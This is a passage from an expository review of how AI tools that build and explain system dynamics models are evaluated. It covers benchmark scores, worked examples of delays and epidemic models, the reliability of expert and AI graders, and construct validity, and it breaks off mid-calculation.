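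With a stock-and-flow model, the program can also switch off one link at a time and check whether the behaviour changes. This is a better test, but the result depends on the conditions. In the first ten weeks of the marketing manager's product, removing the market limit changes the number of adopters by only five. A program that pruned links based on those weeks would delete the most important link in the model. It would have to repeat the test over longer periods and under extreme conditions before recommending any cuts.

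### Leaving things out

John Morecroft's 2025 criticism of SDBot concerns the test passage as well as one redundant link. The passage describes loops that Forrester had already worked out. It states that the firm orders capacity only in response to delivery delay, so SDBot did not have to choose among possible influences. In practice, many things can influence a firm's investment, and managers may mention several of them in interviews. Morecroft writes that it took a skilled modeller to realise that delivery delay was the dominant one in this firm. He doubts that success on such passages shows an ability to find loops in a new situation.

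Skilled modellers "leave out many potential links," as Morecroft puts it, partly for neatness and partly because people use limited information to make decisions. In a supply chain, a factory's managers could in theory plan production using customer demand and the stocks of every retailer and wholesaler. But they usually pay most attention to distributors' orders and their own inventory, because nobody can make sense of everything, a limit economists call bounded rationality. A realistic model therefore needs to link each decision to only a few sources of information.

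An extra arrow can therefore be a factual error even if the information is relevant. A link from customer demand to factory production implies that the factory's managers see that demand and act on it. If they don't, simulated production will depend on information that the real managers don't use, and the model may fail to reproduce the problem they want to solve.

There is still a good case for letting AI tools draft diagrams with many possible links and having people remove the bad ones, because drawing diagrams from interviews by hand takes a lot of work and deleting a bad arrow is usually easier than thinking of a missing one. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues suggest running a tool on the recording of a group modelling session to find feedback loops that the facilitator missed. They also tell users to check every link, its sign and the reasoning behind it.

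Morecroft isn't persuaded that this would help beginners, who lack the judgement to pick out the links that matter. A novice who receives 60 plausible links may keep all 60. But Morecroft accepts that comparing an AI diagram with a human one could be useful if the differences make people think again, and expects the tools to improve.

The disagreement is partly about which stage of the work to judge. A draft for an experienced modeller should miss as little as possible, so recall matters more than precision. Unnecessary links do more harm in a finished model, or in one that a beginner will use unchanged. A test suite could measure drafting and pruning separately by asking the tool for a broad draft, then asking it to keep only what is needed to explain a particular problem. The second request would test something much closer to the ability that Morecroft found missing.

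### Delays

The missing delay in SDBot's shortcut can change a model's behaviour completely. Morecroft describes a standard rule for how managers adjust a resource:

corrective action = (desired resource − apparent resource) / time to correct the gap

Suppose a factory has 100 machines and wants 140. Each month its managers order half the number they are short of, ignoring any machines already on order. The table shows what happens if new machines take one month or three months to arrive:

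| Month | Machines with a one-month delay | Machines with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 100 |
| 3 | 135 | 120 |
| 4 | 137.5 | 140 |
| 5 | 138.8 | 160 |
| 6 | 139.4 | 170 |

With the short delay, the number of machines approaches 140 smoothly. With the longer one, the managers keep ordering while they wait and end up with 30 machines too many. The causal links and their signs are the same in both cases, so a test that checks only links and signs can't distinguish them.

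Metcalf and Schoenberg include reasoning about feedback and delays among the goals of the causal reasoning test for diagrams, but the scoring rule they describe covers only variables, links and polarity. In SDBot's printed output, the delay in acquiring capacity appears only in the written explanation of a link. A program could check delays more easily if every link had a separate field for them and the experts' bundles specified which links should have a delay.

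Some checks on stock-and-flow models follow from mathematics. Morecroft recounts a 1975 argument by Nathaniel Mass and Peter Senge about rabbits in a closed field. If the rabbit population is the model's only stock, it can't overshoot its limit and then fall back. It would first have to reach a level where births equal deaths. At that level the population stops changing, and since births and deaths depend only on the population, they stay equal and the population stays there.

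An overshoot therefore requires at least one more stock, such as the machines on order in the factory. A program can count the stocks, including those hidden inside delay functions. If the user wants to explain a boom and bust but the model has only one stock and constant inputs, the program can reject the model without running it.

A sound model structure requires more than preserving the feedback loops. *A Feasibility Study on CLDs-to-SFDs Conversion Process Via AI Agent Modular Capabilities* (Lin, 2026) used an AI agent to turn causal loop diagrams into stock-and-flow models. In the initial results, every model kept the main loops but had structural problems.

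### Evidence for each link

Traceability makes the other qualities easier to judge, because a modeller can look up why a link is there. SDBot supported this well by printing, for each link, a sentence of reasoning and the passage the link came from. For the shortcut in Forrester's firm, it quoted the summary sentence, so a reader can see how the mistake arose.

The printed explanations expose other faults, including wrong signs like the one on the link from attractiveness to order rate. For the link from order backlog to delivery delay, SDBot quoted a sentence that doesn't mention the backlog, although the link is correct and another sentence in the passage supports it.

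A program can easily check that every link has a quotation and that the quotation appears in the source. The backlog link would pass both checks. To find the mismatch, a person, or perhaps another language model, has to read the quotation and decide whether it supports the link.

Morecroft emphasises that the best information about how an organisation works is often in the heads of experienced people and rarely in written or numerical records. A test that accepted only quotations from documents as evidence for a model would push tools towards what is written down. A modeller could instead record who supplied each link and when, for example "head nurse, interview in March".

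Morecroft considers people a rich source of information on how their organisation makes decisions, but unreliable on how the whole system will behave, since nobody can work out the effects of several feedback loops in their head. For example, a head nurse's statement that managers approve overtime whenever a ward is two nurses short is good evidence for a link between understaffing and overtime. But if the nurse predicts that hiring ten nurses will end the shortage within a year, the modeller should test that prediction with the simulation, not build it into the model's structure.

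### Models built from modules

Modellers often divide large models into modules, each with a limited job. *Modularization and Integration of Stock-and-Flow Models using ChatPySD* requires each module to have a clearly defined function, contain at least one core stock and run on its own. A modeller can then test a module under extreme conditions before connecting it to anything else. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) envisages modellers building new models from pieces that others have already vetted or reviewed, which would spread the work of careful checking over many projects.

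In 2026, BEAMS gained three categories of tests for AI tools that work with modular stock-and-flow models: translating a description into modules, modifying an existing modular model, and reasoning about what a modular model should contain. *Evaluating the Capabilities of AI-Enabled Tools to Build and Edit Models* reports that the tools handled modules competently and excelled at translation and modification. They did less well at reasoning, and their performance fell as the tasks became more complex. Tests of ordinary models showed the same pattern. Running several tools in succession might improve the reasoning.

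The main difficulty was with "ghosts" that cross from one module to another. A ghost is a copy of a variable's symbol that lets a modeller use the variable in another part of the model without defining it again. Suppose the hospital model has one module for staffing and another for patients. The number of nurses changes in the staffing module and affects waiting times in the patient module, so the patient module needs a ghost of it. If the tool instead creates a new variable there called "nurses", with a fixed value of 200, both modules will run and each may pass every test on its own. But resignations in the staffing module will no longer affect waiting times, so the model will lack the loop that the modeller wanted to study.

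## Usefulness to the people who build and use a model

A hospital model can include every loop it needs and still be useless to the hospital. It may take a week to run when the board needs results the next day, or the staff may be unable to interpret its output. Such a model lacks adequacy for purpose, which means being good enough for a stated use by stated users.

### One epidemic model, two users

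The philosopher Wendy Parker defines a model's adequacy for a purpose in two ways in *Model Evaluation* (2020). A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose that time. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The second definition matters more to someone choosing a tool, because a bad model can get one forecast right by luck.

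Parker holds that a model's adequacy depends jointly on what it represents, who uses it, how they use it, the circumstances and the goal. A model with very accurate equations can fail to explain anything if the equations are too complex for its users.

Suppose a tool builds the standard epidemic model for a town of 100,000 people. At first each contagious person infects two others, and the spread slows as the town runs out of people to infect. A biology teacher wants to show a class why an epidemic ends before everyone has caught the disease. A hospital planner wants to know how many beds the town will need at the peak. In this model, the share of the town that is contagious at the peak is

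1 − (1 + ln 2) / 2 ≈ 15.3%

If 2% of contagious people are in hospital at any time, the town needs 307 beds. But people who see their neighbours fall ill tend to stay at home, and the model leaves this out. A modeller could add it as a balancing loop:

contacts = normal contacts / (1 + *k* × share contagious)

With *k* = 20, people halve their contacts when 5% of the town is contagious, compared with 20% when *k* = 5.

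| Version of the model | Contagious at the peak | Beds at the peak | Never infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 15.3% | 307 | 20% |
| Weak reaction (*k* = 5) | 7.5% | 151 | 35% |
| Strong reaction (*k* = 20) | 3.3% | 65 | 45% |

The teacher's lesson holds in every row, and the first version is the easiest to explain, so it is adequate for teaching. It is inadequate for planning because a planner who used it could order almost five times too many beds.

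That failure is still one of structural quality, because the model lacks a mechanism that matters for the planner's question. Suppose instead that the tool includes the loop and sets *k* to 20 by default, but people in this town react weakly. An experienced modeller would know that *k* is a guess, try several values and plan for a range. A manager who has never seen the model might keep the default and prepare 65 beds when the town will need 151. The model is adequate only for the modeller, even though its structure and the question are the same for both users.

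Parker defends the verdict against the concern that it unfairly blames the model for the manager's mistake. The verdict applies only to that use of the model, Parker says, and the best remedy may be to change something else, such as the method. For example, the manager could get some training, or the tool could display a warning next to *k*.

Another objection is that adequacy depends on so many things that evaluators will often be unable to judge it. Parker suggests looking for a less demanding purpose that the model does serve. For example, the epidemic model may be unable to predict the number of beds but still show the planner how much that number depends on how people react.

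Scientists already make such distinctions. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. Parker also describes a study of water policy in the Rhine delta, in which researchers had five years to compare many policies running to the end of the century. They wanted a model that was fast and transparent as well as accurate enough. Most of the futures they simulated will never happen, so they couldn't test the forecasts directly. Instead they checked, for example, whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount.

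AI modelling tools make this kind of evaluation harder because their developers rarely know who will use them or for what. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who produce data are separate from those who use them. Similarly, a tool's developer can test it for a few stated uses but can't certify it for every planner and teacher who might download it.

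Users can also have goals other than accuracy. Lusk and Elliott (2022) argue in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* that scientific assessment should allow for goals traditionally regarded as outside science. The planner, for instance, may reasonably prefer a model that errs towards too many beds, because having too few would do more harm.

### Three tests of assistance

A tool could help the manager most by pointing out that *k* is a guess and asking how people in the town have behaved so far. This wouldn't change the model, so a test that scores only models would give the tool no credit for it.

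The BEAMS Initiative therefore has three sets of tests for discussion engines such as Seldon. Metcalf and Schoenberg describe them as follows:

- **Explaining behaviour (6 tests).** The tool receives a model and an analysis of which feedback loops dominate it at which times. It has to explain why the model behaves as it does, and its answer must contain every fact on a list.
- **Suggesting building steps (4 tests).** The tool receives a problem and some background, and has to propose steps for building a model, such as defining the main stocks and flows. A language model checks the answer against a list of steps chosen by experts.
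- **Finding errors (7 tests).** The tool receives a model with known errors. It has to name each faulty variable and explain what is wrong with it, in any wording.

An answer fails a test if it misses one item on the list of facts. For the marketing manager's product, with a market of 100,000, the list might include a reinforcing loop, a balancing loop and a switch in dominance at about week 34.5, when half the market has adopted. An answer that described growth slowing as the market filled up, but didn't give the week of the switch, would fail even though a manager might find it perfectly helpful.

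In the explanation test, the tool turns someone else's analysis into prose, which resembles causal translation in reverse. The test can't show whether a reader understands that prose. *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations* (2025) argues for tailoring explanations to their audience, using suicide prevention as its example. A teacher and a hospital planner would need different explanations of the same epidemic, but a tool that gave both the same list of facts would pass the test.

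The first three columns below show the May 2026 scores. The last column shows how often the same language models succeeded when they ran the engine that builds stock-and-flow models and had to repair the errors on their own.

| Language model | Explaining behaviour | Building steps | Finding errors | Repairing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 28.6% |
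| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 100% | 71.4% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7% | 75% | 85.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 100% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 50% | 50% | 85.7% | 28.6% |

Explaining behaviour was the hardest of the three discussion tasks. Across the seven language models, Seldon passed 27 of 42 explanation tests (64%), compared with 24 of 28 for building steps (86%) and 43 of 49 for finding errors (88%). As with the causal reasoning tests, there are too few tests to rank the individual models.

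These results don't carry over to every language model. Leitch also ran the discussion tests on local models, in six combinations of model and software. Two of the six passed half of the error-finding tests they completed, and the other four passed none. The requests in that category are 80,000 to 146,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and some of the combinations ran out of memory.

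Waiting times matter too. Metcalf and Schoenberg report that high-scoring cloud models took about 25 seconds on average to answer a discussion request. In Leitch's tests, the two local models that could find errors, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 19 and 25 minutes per explanation. Someone studying a model overnight could wait that long, but a group of nurses and managers in a two-hour meeting couldn't.

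### Finding an error and repairing it

The largest gap in the table is between finding errors (43 successes out of 49) and repairing them (11 out of 49). Gemini 3.1 Pro explained the errors in all seven models but repaired none of them.

Part of the difference may come from the format. A discussion engine writes a paragraph, whereas a model-building engine has to return equations in a strict structure without damaging anything else in the model. Metcalf and Schoenberg also attribute part of it to language models' tendency to expand a model when asked to change it. The scoring may favor the discussion engine too. As they describe the rule, a tool fails if it misses an error but not if it reports one that doesn't exist, so a tool that listed twenty errors, two of them real, could pass.

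They propose passing Seldon's findings to the model-building engine as evidence. Seldon would detect and explain the errors and propose remedies, and the engine would make the repairs. Having this narrower task might stop the engine from adding new material. They present the approach as promising but give no results for it.

A person can also make the repair, and can find out facts that a tool repairing the model by itself would have to guess. In the warehouse model that shipped goods it didn't have, a discussion tool might report that shipments don't depend on inventory. The modeller would then find out what happens when the real warehouse runs out of stock. It might stop shipping or send goods from another depot, and these would need different equations.

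This division of labour suits people who can recognise a false alarm, but a beginner who receives twenty warnings may change eighteen things that were already right.

### What modellers learn if a tool builds the model

Schoenberg argues in *Building and Learning with Models Using AI* that the tools now build and explain models with little instruction or correction, so users can think about validity and problem solving instead of the details of implementation and analysis. *Open Source Tools for AI Supported System Dynamics Modeling & Analysis* similarly predicts a shift towards interpretation and validation.

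But Schoenberg and colleagues also warned in 2025 that AI may attract more people to system dynamics while fewer of them engage in the process of systems thinking. They worried that easier model building could lead to worse models and less learning.

The disagreement is about whether people learn from the work that the tool takes over. Some of that work is drudgery, such as typing the same unit into forty variables. But someone who writes the equation for shipments has to ask what happens when the warehouse is empty, and so discovers a missing feedback loop. Schoenberg's "implementation details" include both kinds of work.

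Research from before these tools doesn't settle whether automating model building reduces what people learn. O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, reviewed 32 empirical studies published between 2010 and 2024. In 16 of them people helped to build a model, and in 19 they used an existing one. In theory, people learn from building a model because it brings hidden assumptions into the open, and they learn from using one when a simulation surprises them. If people learn as much from using a finished model as from building one, automation should do little harm.

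Only three of the studies included both approaches, so there are few direct comparisons. Researchers also tended to measure different things. Eight of the 19 studies of existing models measured how well people made decisions, compared with one of the 16 studies of model building. All the studies that measured decisions were laboratory experiments. O'Neill and colleagues found no field evidence in the set that working with a model improves real decisions, so the learning that people might lose through automation is poorly documented.

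Two of their findings give Schoenberg's view some support. In one line of experiments, people who understood only the key feedback loops could still make good decisions. People can also learn from simulators, although the results depend heavily on guidance, such as a discussion afterwards. But good performance doesn't prove understanding, because people may only have learned to play the game.

*Archetype-Based Organizational Change* (Araujo, 2026) describes a classroom study that shows both the hope and the worry. The students were 28 business undergraduates with no training in system dynamics. Over three two-hour sessions, they worked in six teams to analyse a mining company that had lost about four months of extraction to heavy rain. Each team chose from six ready-made structures, and the instructor helped them draw causal loop diagrams with AI.

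Five of the six teams chose the same structure, Limits to Growth. One team did clearly better than the others, several had partial insights, and one wrote a much weaker report. Araujo thinks the AI let students concentrate on interpretation instead of notation, and that the exercise helped them understand the company's problem more deeply. But some students looked for shortcuts to avoid thinking, and most teams struggled to design policies from their diagrams.

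The study had no comparison group and no marking scheme for the system dynamics part, and the instructor helped a lot, so it can't show whether the students would have learned more by drawing the diagrams themselves. It does suggest that students who save time on notation won't necessarily spend that time on the problem.

How the tool behaves probably matters as well. In an economics course described by Fortune (2026), students used Macro Buddy, a chatbot designed to help them reason. Students who worked in groups without it improved less than those in the other study formats. The researchers suggest that explaining ideas to classmates while testing one's understanding with the chatbot may deepen learning over time. Macro Buddy doesn't build models, so the result is at best a hint that a modelling tool could teach more by asking questions than by delivering a finished diagram.

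A better experiment would randomly assign people to build a model by hand, build one with AI or study a finished one, and then give them all a similar problem several weeks later. O'Neill and colleagues recommend most of this design for comparing people who build a model with people who use one, and an AI group would be easy to add.

### Whose causes get into the model

A tool can also help its user while harming the people its model represents. Language models learn mostly from written text, and Schoenberg and colleagues list children, older adults, indigenous societies and people in places with little internet access as groups whose ideas about causes may be missing from the web. If a tool models care homes from what managers and researchers have published, the model may leave out residents' explanations of why they fall at night.

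Schoenberg and colleagues cite Martin and colleagues (2020), who argued that leaving out the causal knowledge of key stakeholders, especially people with lived experience of the system, creates a systematic bias that can make a model less useful. Martin and colleagues proposed participatory modelling, in which these people help build the model. Including them is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects accuracy. For example, a resident may know that the night light is broken when the published literature discusses medication.

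AI can sometimes broaden a model. In *Integrating AI language models in qualitative research*, Jalali and Akhavan (2024) revisited their earlier study of obesity prevention programmes, which drew on more than 40 interviews and produced a diagram from the managers' point of view. They gave GPT-4 the transcripts in three separate sessions, in a different order each time, and it listed 31 feedback loops, many of them overlapping. Some of the loops were about employees, whom the original diagram had left out. In one, a heavy workload keeps employees from taking part in the programmes, so they miss the gains in health and energy that might have eased the workload.

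GPT-4 also missed things, including how a programme's components wear away over time. Jalali and Akhavan describe its reading of the interviews as objective, which goes too far. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much its training shaped the results. The idea that busy people skip wellness programmes is common on the web, so GPT-4 may have picked it up there rather than from the interviews. They also warn that language models may absorb only the dominant worldviews in their training data.

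An AI tool can explain a problem differently from local experts. In *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, a study of population change, Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues held three group modelling sessions and a workshop, then asked GPT-4o for its own diagram. The experts' diagram emphasised the local social and policy setting. In GPT-4o's diagram, falling birth rates resulted from globalisation and modernisation, patterns were similar across cultures, and government decisions had less influence.

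The researchers considered the two views complementary and merged them. They then had ChatGPT revise the result using a collection that included 28 journal articles and six reports, and a panel of experts reviewed it. Merging produced a richer diagram, but it can hide a disagreement. If the experts think government policy strongly affects birth rates and the AI's diagram implies that it barely does, a government deciding whether to spend money on such a policy needs to see both versions. Checking links against published articles may improve their accuracy, but it won't add the views of people who don't publish.

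BEAMS had no test for bias as of July 2026. Metcalf and Schoenberg said that work on one was under way, and their idea is to check whether a tool can express model structures that reflect alternative perspectives. Such a test might use two accounts of why a hospital pays for so much overtime:

- A manager says that calling in sick has become too easy: ease of calling in sick → (+) absences → (+) overtime.
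- A nurse says that overtime wears people out: overtime → (+) exhaustion → (+) absences → (+) overtime.

The nurse's account describes a reinforcing loop, and the manager's has no loop. The two accounts also lead to different policies. Stricter rules on sick leave would help if the manager is right, but might keep exhausted nurses at work if the nurse is right.

The tool would draw a separate diagram of each account. To pass, it would have to include all the links from that account in each diagram and none from the other. The evaluators would then swap the speakers, so that the manager blamed exhaustion and the nurse blamed sick leave, and check that the links stayed the same. A tool that drew the exhaustion loop faithfully only when a manager described it would fail. The existing translation test can't reveal this bias because it uses made-up things, such as frimbulators, in which nobody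 has a vested interest.

A further test could be to ask the tool fifty times why overtime is high, without giving it either account. If 45 of the answers gave sick leave as the cause, users should know about that tendency, though it wouldn't necessarily be a bias, since the evidence might support the manager's account. The first test is also limited, because a tool that can express any account will also express a mistaken one.

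Neither test would reveal an explanation that nobody had thought to include, such as one known only to the night cleaners. Someone has to ask the cleaners, and that takes time. *Automating Group Model Building Sessions with LLM-Based Agents Acting as Domain Experts* explores having AI agents play the experts in a simulated session, because real experts are often unavailable. The agents draw on documents to produce a preliminary diagram before the modeller meets any stakeholders. This could be good preparation for the meeting, but if it replaced the meeting, the model would again contain only what somebody had written down.

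## How far experts, AI graders and scores can be trusted

A program can grade a diagram about made-up things such as frimbulators because it also generated the correct answer. Nobody has a correct answer for a hospital that is losing its nurses, so experts have to decide which links the diagram needs. A person or a language model then compares the tool's work with that decision, and evaluators turn the results into a score. Errors can occur at any of these steps, and a leaderboard percentage doesn't show which step caused them.

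### Does a test measure the quality it names?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the quality the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure personality directly to check a personality test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI in *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for language models. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, such as mathematical reasoning; a task that stands in for it, such as school word problems; and a metric, such as the share of answers that match exactly. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented evidence that the task and metric captured the phenomenon, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

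The causal translation test has high construct validity as a measure of how well a tool reads simple causal sentences. But Metcalf and Schoenberg list it under the principle "deliver high quality models", and it is much weaker evidence that a tool does that.

A test should also measure only the skill it is meant to measure. When o3-mini failed for writing "Frimbulator Count", the test was measuring how well it followed naming instructions as well as how well it identified causal links. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such secondary skills separately. A developer could, for instance, score the translation tests twice, once strictly and once allowing name changes, and publish both results.

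Tests that measure the same quality should also give similar results, which psychologists call convergent validity. The conformance tests do badly by this standard. In the May 2026 scores, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed 12 of 18 conformance tests on diagrams, the lowest score among the seven language models, and 12 of 18 on stock-and-flow models, the highest. Across all seven, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.6, but it should be positive if both sets of tests measure a tendency to follow instructions.

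With only seven language models, this could be chance. Or conformance may partly measure the size of the simulation models each language model tends to build. A language model that builds small ones would often miss a required minimum in a diagram but stay under the maximum in a stock-and-flow model, where equations quickly bring a model up to the limit. A developer could check this by listing which instructions each language model broke.

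The most useful check would be whether a high score predicts good work on real projects. General benchmarks give some reason to doubt that it does. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six language models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its own index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises the concern that tests built from figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory data. The gap between test and real data is probably wider for simulation models, because Frimbulator sentences are even tidier than published figures, and a transcript of an interview with a tired nurse is probably messier than most laboratory data.

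### How three modellers made a reference answer

Three modellers made the reference diagrams for SDBot's second test, in the paper that Morecroft reproduces. Working separately, they read the 30 written answers and noted the links and loops in each. They then met to go through the cases where they differed, and drew the final diagrams from the agreed notes.

This procedure is sensible because working separately keeps the most confident modeller from deciding everything, and the modellers can correct mistakes when they meet. But the finished diagrams don't show where the modellers differed, and the paper doesn't report how often they did, so SDBot's score of 56% of the links is hard to interpret. SDBot was nearly as good as a person if a modeller working alone typically found 65% of the agreed links, but far behind if the typical figure was 95%.

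Experts can disagree a lot even on fairly factual questions. Pairs of reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study independently answered 30 multiple-choice questions about each of 46 papers, such as how the benchmark had chosen its test items. The researchers measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

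A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question with chance agreement set at 50%, that would mean agreeing 76% of the time.

### When experts judge quality

Judging how good something is can be much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how experts judge research proposals in AI safety. Proposals differ from simulation models, but the experts had a similar problem, because several proposals could be good and no program could pick the best.

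Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that researcher's discussion.

The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons, and agreement on them was 68%. Discussion therefore didn't increase agreement overall, though it may have helped the experts recognise which of their judgements were sound.

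The final benchmark kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

Much of the improvement came from discarding hard cases. A modelling benchmark built the same way would keep links that almost any modeller would draw, such as the one from contagious people to new infections. It would probably drop questions that modellers disagree about, such as whether pay at a rival hospital belongs in the model, even though that question could matter more to the hospital being modelled than all the easy ones.

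A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. More time would probably have raised agreement somewhat, since some of the disagreements were simple mistakes.

### What a disagreement means

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to help sort the causes of their disagreements. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, an ambiguous question or not knowing about earlier work. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work. In 21%, they valued importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

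Modellers can disagree for the same reasons, and each calls for a different response. Suppose two modellers can't agree on whether a diagram needs a link from overtime to resignations:

- One of them skipped a page of the interview notes. They can settle this in a minute, and the reference answer should contain the correction.
- One thinks that nurses leave because they are exhausted, and the other thinks that they leave for better pay. These are rival theories. Until someone finds evidence, a fair test should accept either.
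- One wants every cause that the nurses mentioned, and the other wants the smallest diagram that explains the problem. They are using different criteria, and a compromise might suit neither purpose.

If evaluators settle all three cases by majority vote, they treat a difference of theory as a slip. Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that preserve variation in subjective judgements. Evaluators could keep several expert diagrams and compare the tool's diagram with the closest one. They could also require only the links that every expert drew, which is roughly what a list of essential mechanisms does. A third option is partial credit, where a link drawn by two of five experts earns 0.4 points. But this gives a low score to a tool whose diagram matches a minority's, even if the minority is right.

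Research judgement can sometimes be measured by results instead of expert opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments by the computing they needed to reach a given score on eight research tasks. The best system, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task. In *TASTE*, by contrast, the best language model matched the experts' preferences only 60% of the time. The two studies measure different parts of research judgement, so they don't contradict each other, but they show why low agreement with experts doesn't prove bad judgement. For a hospital model, the comparable result would be whether its staffing policy worked, which could take years to find out.

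### Letting a language model do the marking

Suppose a tool has to explain how a new product spreads, and its answer must say that the balancing loop takes over at about week 34.5. The tool writes: "Word of mouth drives sales for the first eight months, and then the shrinking pool of buyers takes over." A program that searches for "34.5" will fail this answer. A human reader would probably pass it, since 34.5 weeks is 7.9 months and the shrinking pool is the balancing loop.

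A language model can make this kind of judgement in seconds. Metcalf and Schoenberg use one to grade their tests of building steps. These tests count a partly covered step as missing, so the AI grader also has to decide what "partly" means.

Recent figures for AI graders come from fields other than simulation modelling. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, an AI grader agreed with legal experts on 79% of individual items, with a kappa of 0.589. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement on 664 yes-or-no items and a kappa of 0.76, but two of the paper's authors did the human marking. Both graders were fairly small language models, and larger ones may do better.

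These rates sound reassuring, but the all-or-nothing scoring of the discussion tests magnifies errors. Suppose an explanation has to cover five facts and does cover them all. If the grader is right about each fact 89.3% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes the answer is

0.893⁵ ≈ 57%

At 79.4% accuracy per fact, the chance falls to about 32%. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the human markers are always right and that mistakes are as common on covered facts as on missing ones. Still, it suggests that evaluators should publish results for each fact as well as for the whole answer.

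A grader that makes many mistakes on individual items can still rank tools well, because random errors tend to average out. *LexRubric* found that different AI graders ranked the tested systems very similarly. But averaging requires many items, and the BEAMS Initiative has only four tests of model-building steps.

Some errors are systematic and don't average out. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed the AI judges' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The judges also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An AI grader comparing two hospital models could make a similar mistake by preferring the one that follows the manager's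 request more literally, even if the request left out something important.

Evaluators can look for these problems before they rely on a grader. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, describes a procedure that hides each answer's author from the AI grader. Several people and five other language models grade a subset of the answers, and the AI grader grades the same subset three times. Modellers could do the same with a few dozen explanations of simulation models.

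Experts differ on how much to trust AI graders even after such checks. *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* (Guo, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) summarises a conference at which Ofir Press, who builds coding benchmarks, argued that AI graders are still too unreliable to serve as ground truth. At the same conference, Zachary Lipton described turning recordings of doctors' appointments into clinical notes, a task with no single correct answer. Lipton considers AI graders essential for working quickly, but their use leaves open how to check the graders themselves. Explaining a model is more like writing a clinical note than fixing a program, because there is no single correct explanation. For simple facts, though, such as the week of the switch, evaluators can often avoid needing an AI grader by asking the tool to put the answer in a separate field, which an ordinary program can check.

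### One expert diagram against many AI diagrams

A language model can also generate diagrams to compare with one made by experts. In 2026, *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models* proposed asking a language model for the same diagram many times and giving each link a confidence score equal to the percentage of AI diagrams that contain it. The method also groups similar variable names from the AI diagrams and suggests variables that the experts may have missed. The researchers tried the approach on a diagram of what puts an electricity grid at risk of outages.

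The proposal is for an early review before people get involved, because interviews and expert reviews are expensive, and it could work well for that. If 38 of 40 AI diagrams of a hospital include sick leave and the experts' diagram doesn't, the experts should at least be able to explain why they left it out.

Treating the confidence score as a grade would be a mistake. Suppose the experts know from interviews that nurses are leaving for better pay across town. If only two of the 40 AI diagrams link pay across town to resignations, that link gets a confidence score of 5%. The link from overtime to exhaustion might appear in 39 diagrams and score 98%. The low score would show only that the true explanation is unusual. A tool that used the interviews to draw the right link would get a lower grade than one that gave the standard explanation of burnout.

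The 40 diagrams are closer to one opinion than to 40, because they all come from one language model. Another 4,000 would give a more precise picture of that model's habits but no new evidence about the hospital. The comparison would also favour tools that run on the same model. Using several language models to draw the diagrams would reduce that bias, but they learn from much of the same text.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness by comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what researchers later published. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. If diagrams follow the same pattern, a collection of AI diagrams would be more useful for spotting a missing topic than for judging a particular link.

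### What one pass in three can show

Even with perfect references and graders, a score from a few tests is very uncertain. Several language models passed one of the three causal reasoning tests for diagrams, which require a set of mechanisms chosen by experts. Let *p* be the share of all possible similar tests that such a tool would pass. A 95% exact interval contains every value of *p* except those that would give a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time.

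The chance of at least one pass in three is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.8%. The chance of at most one pass is

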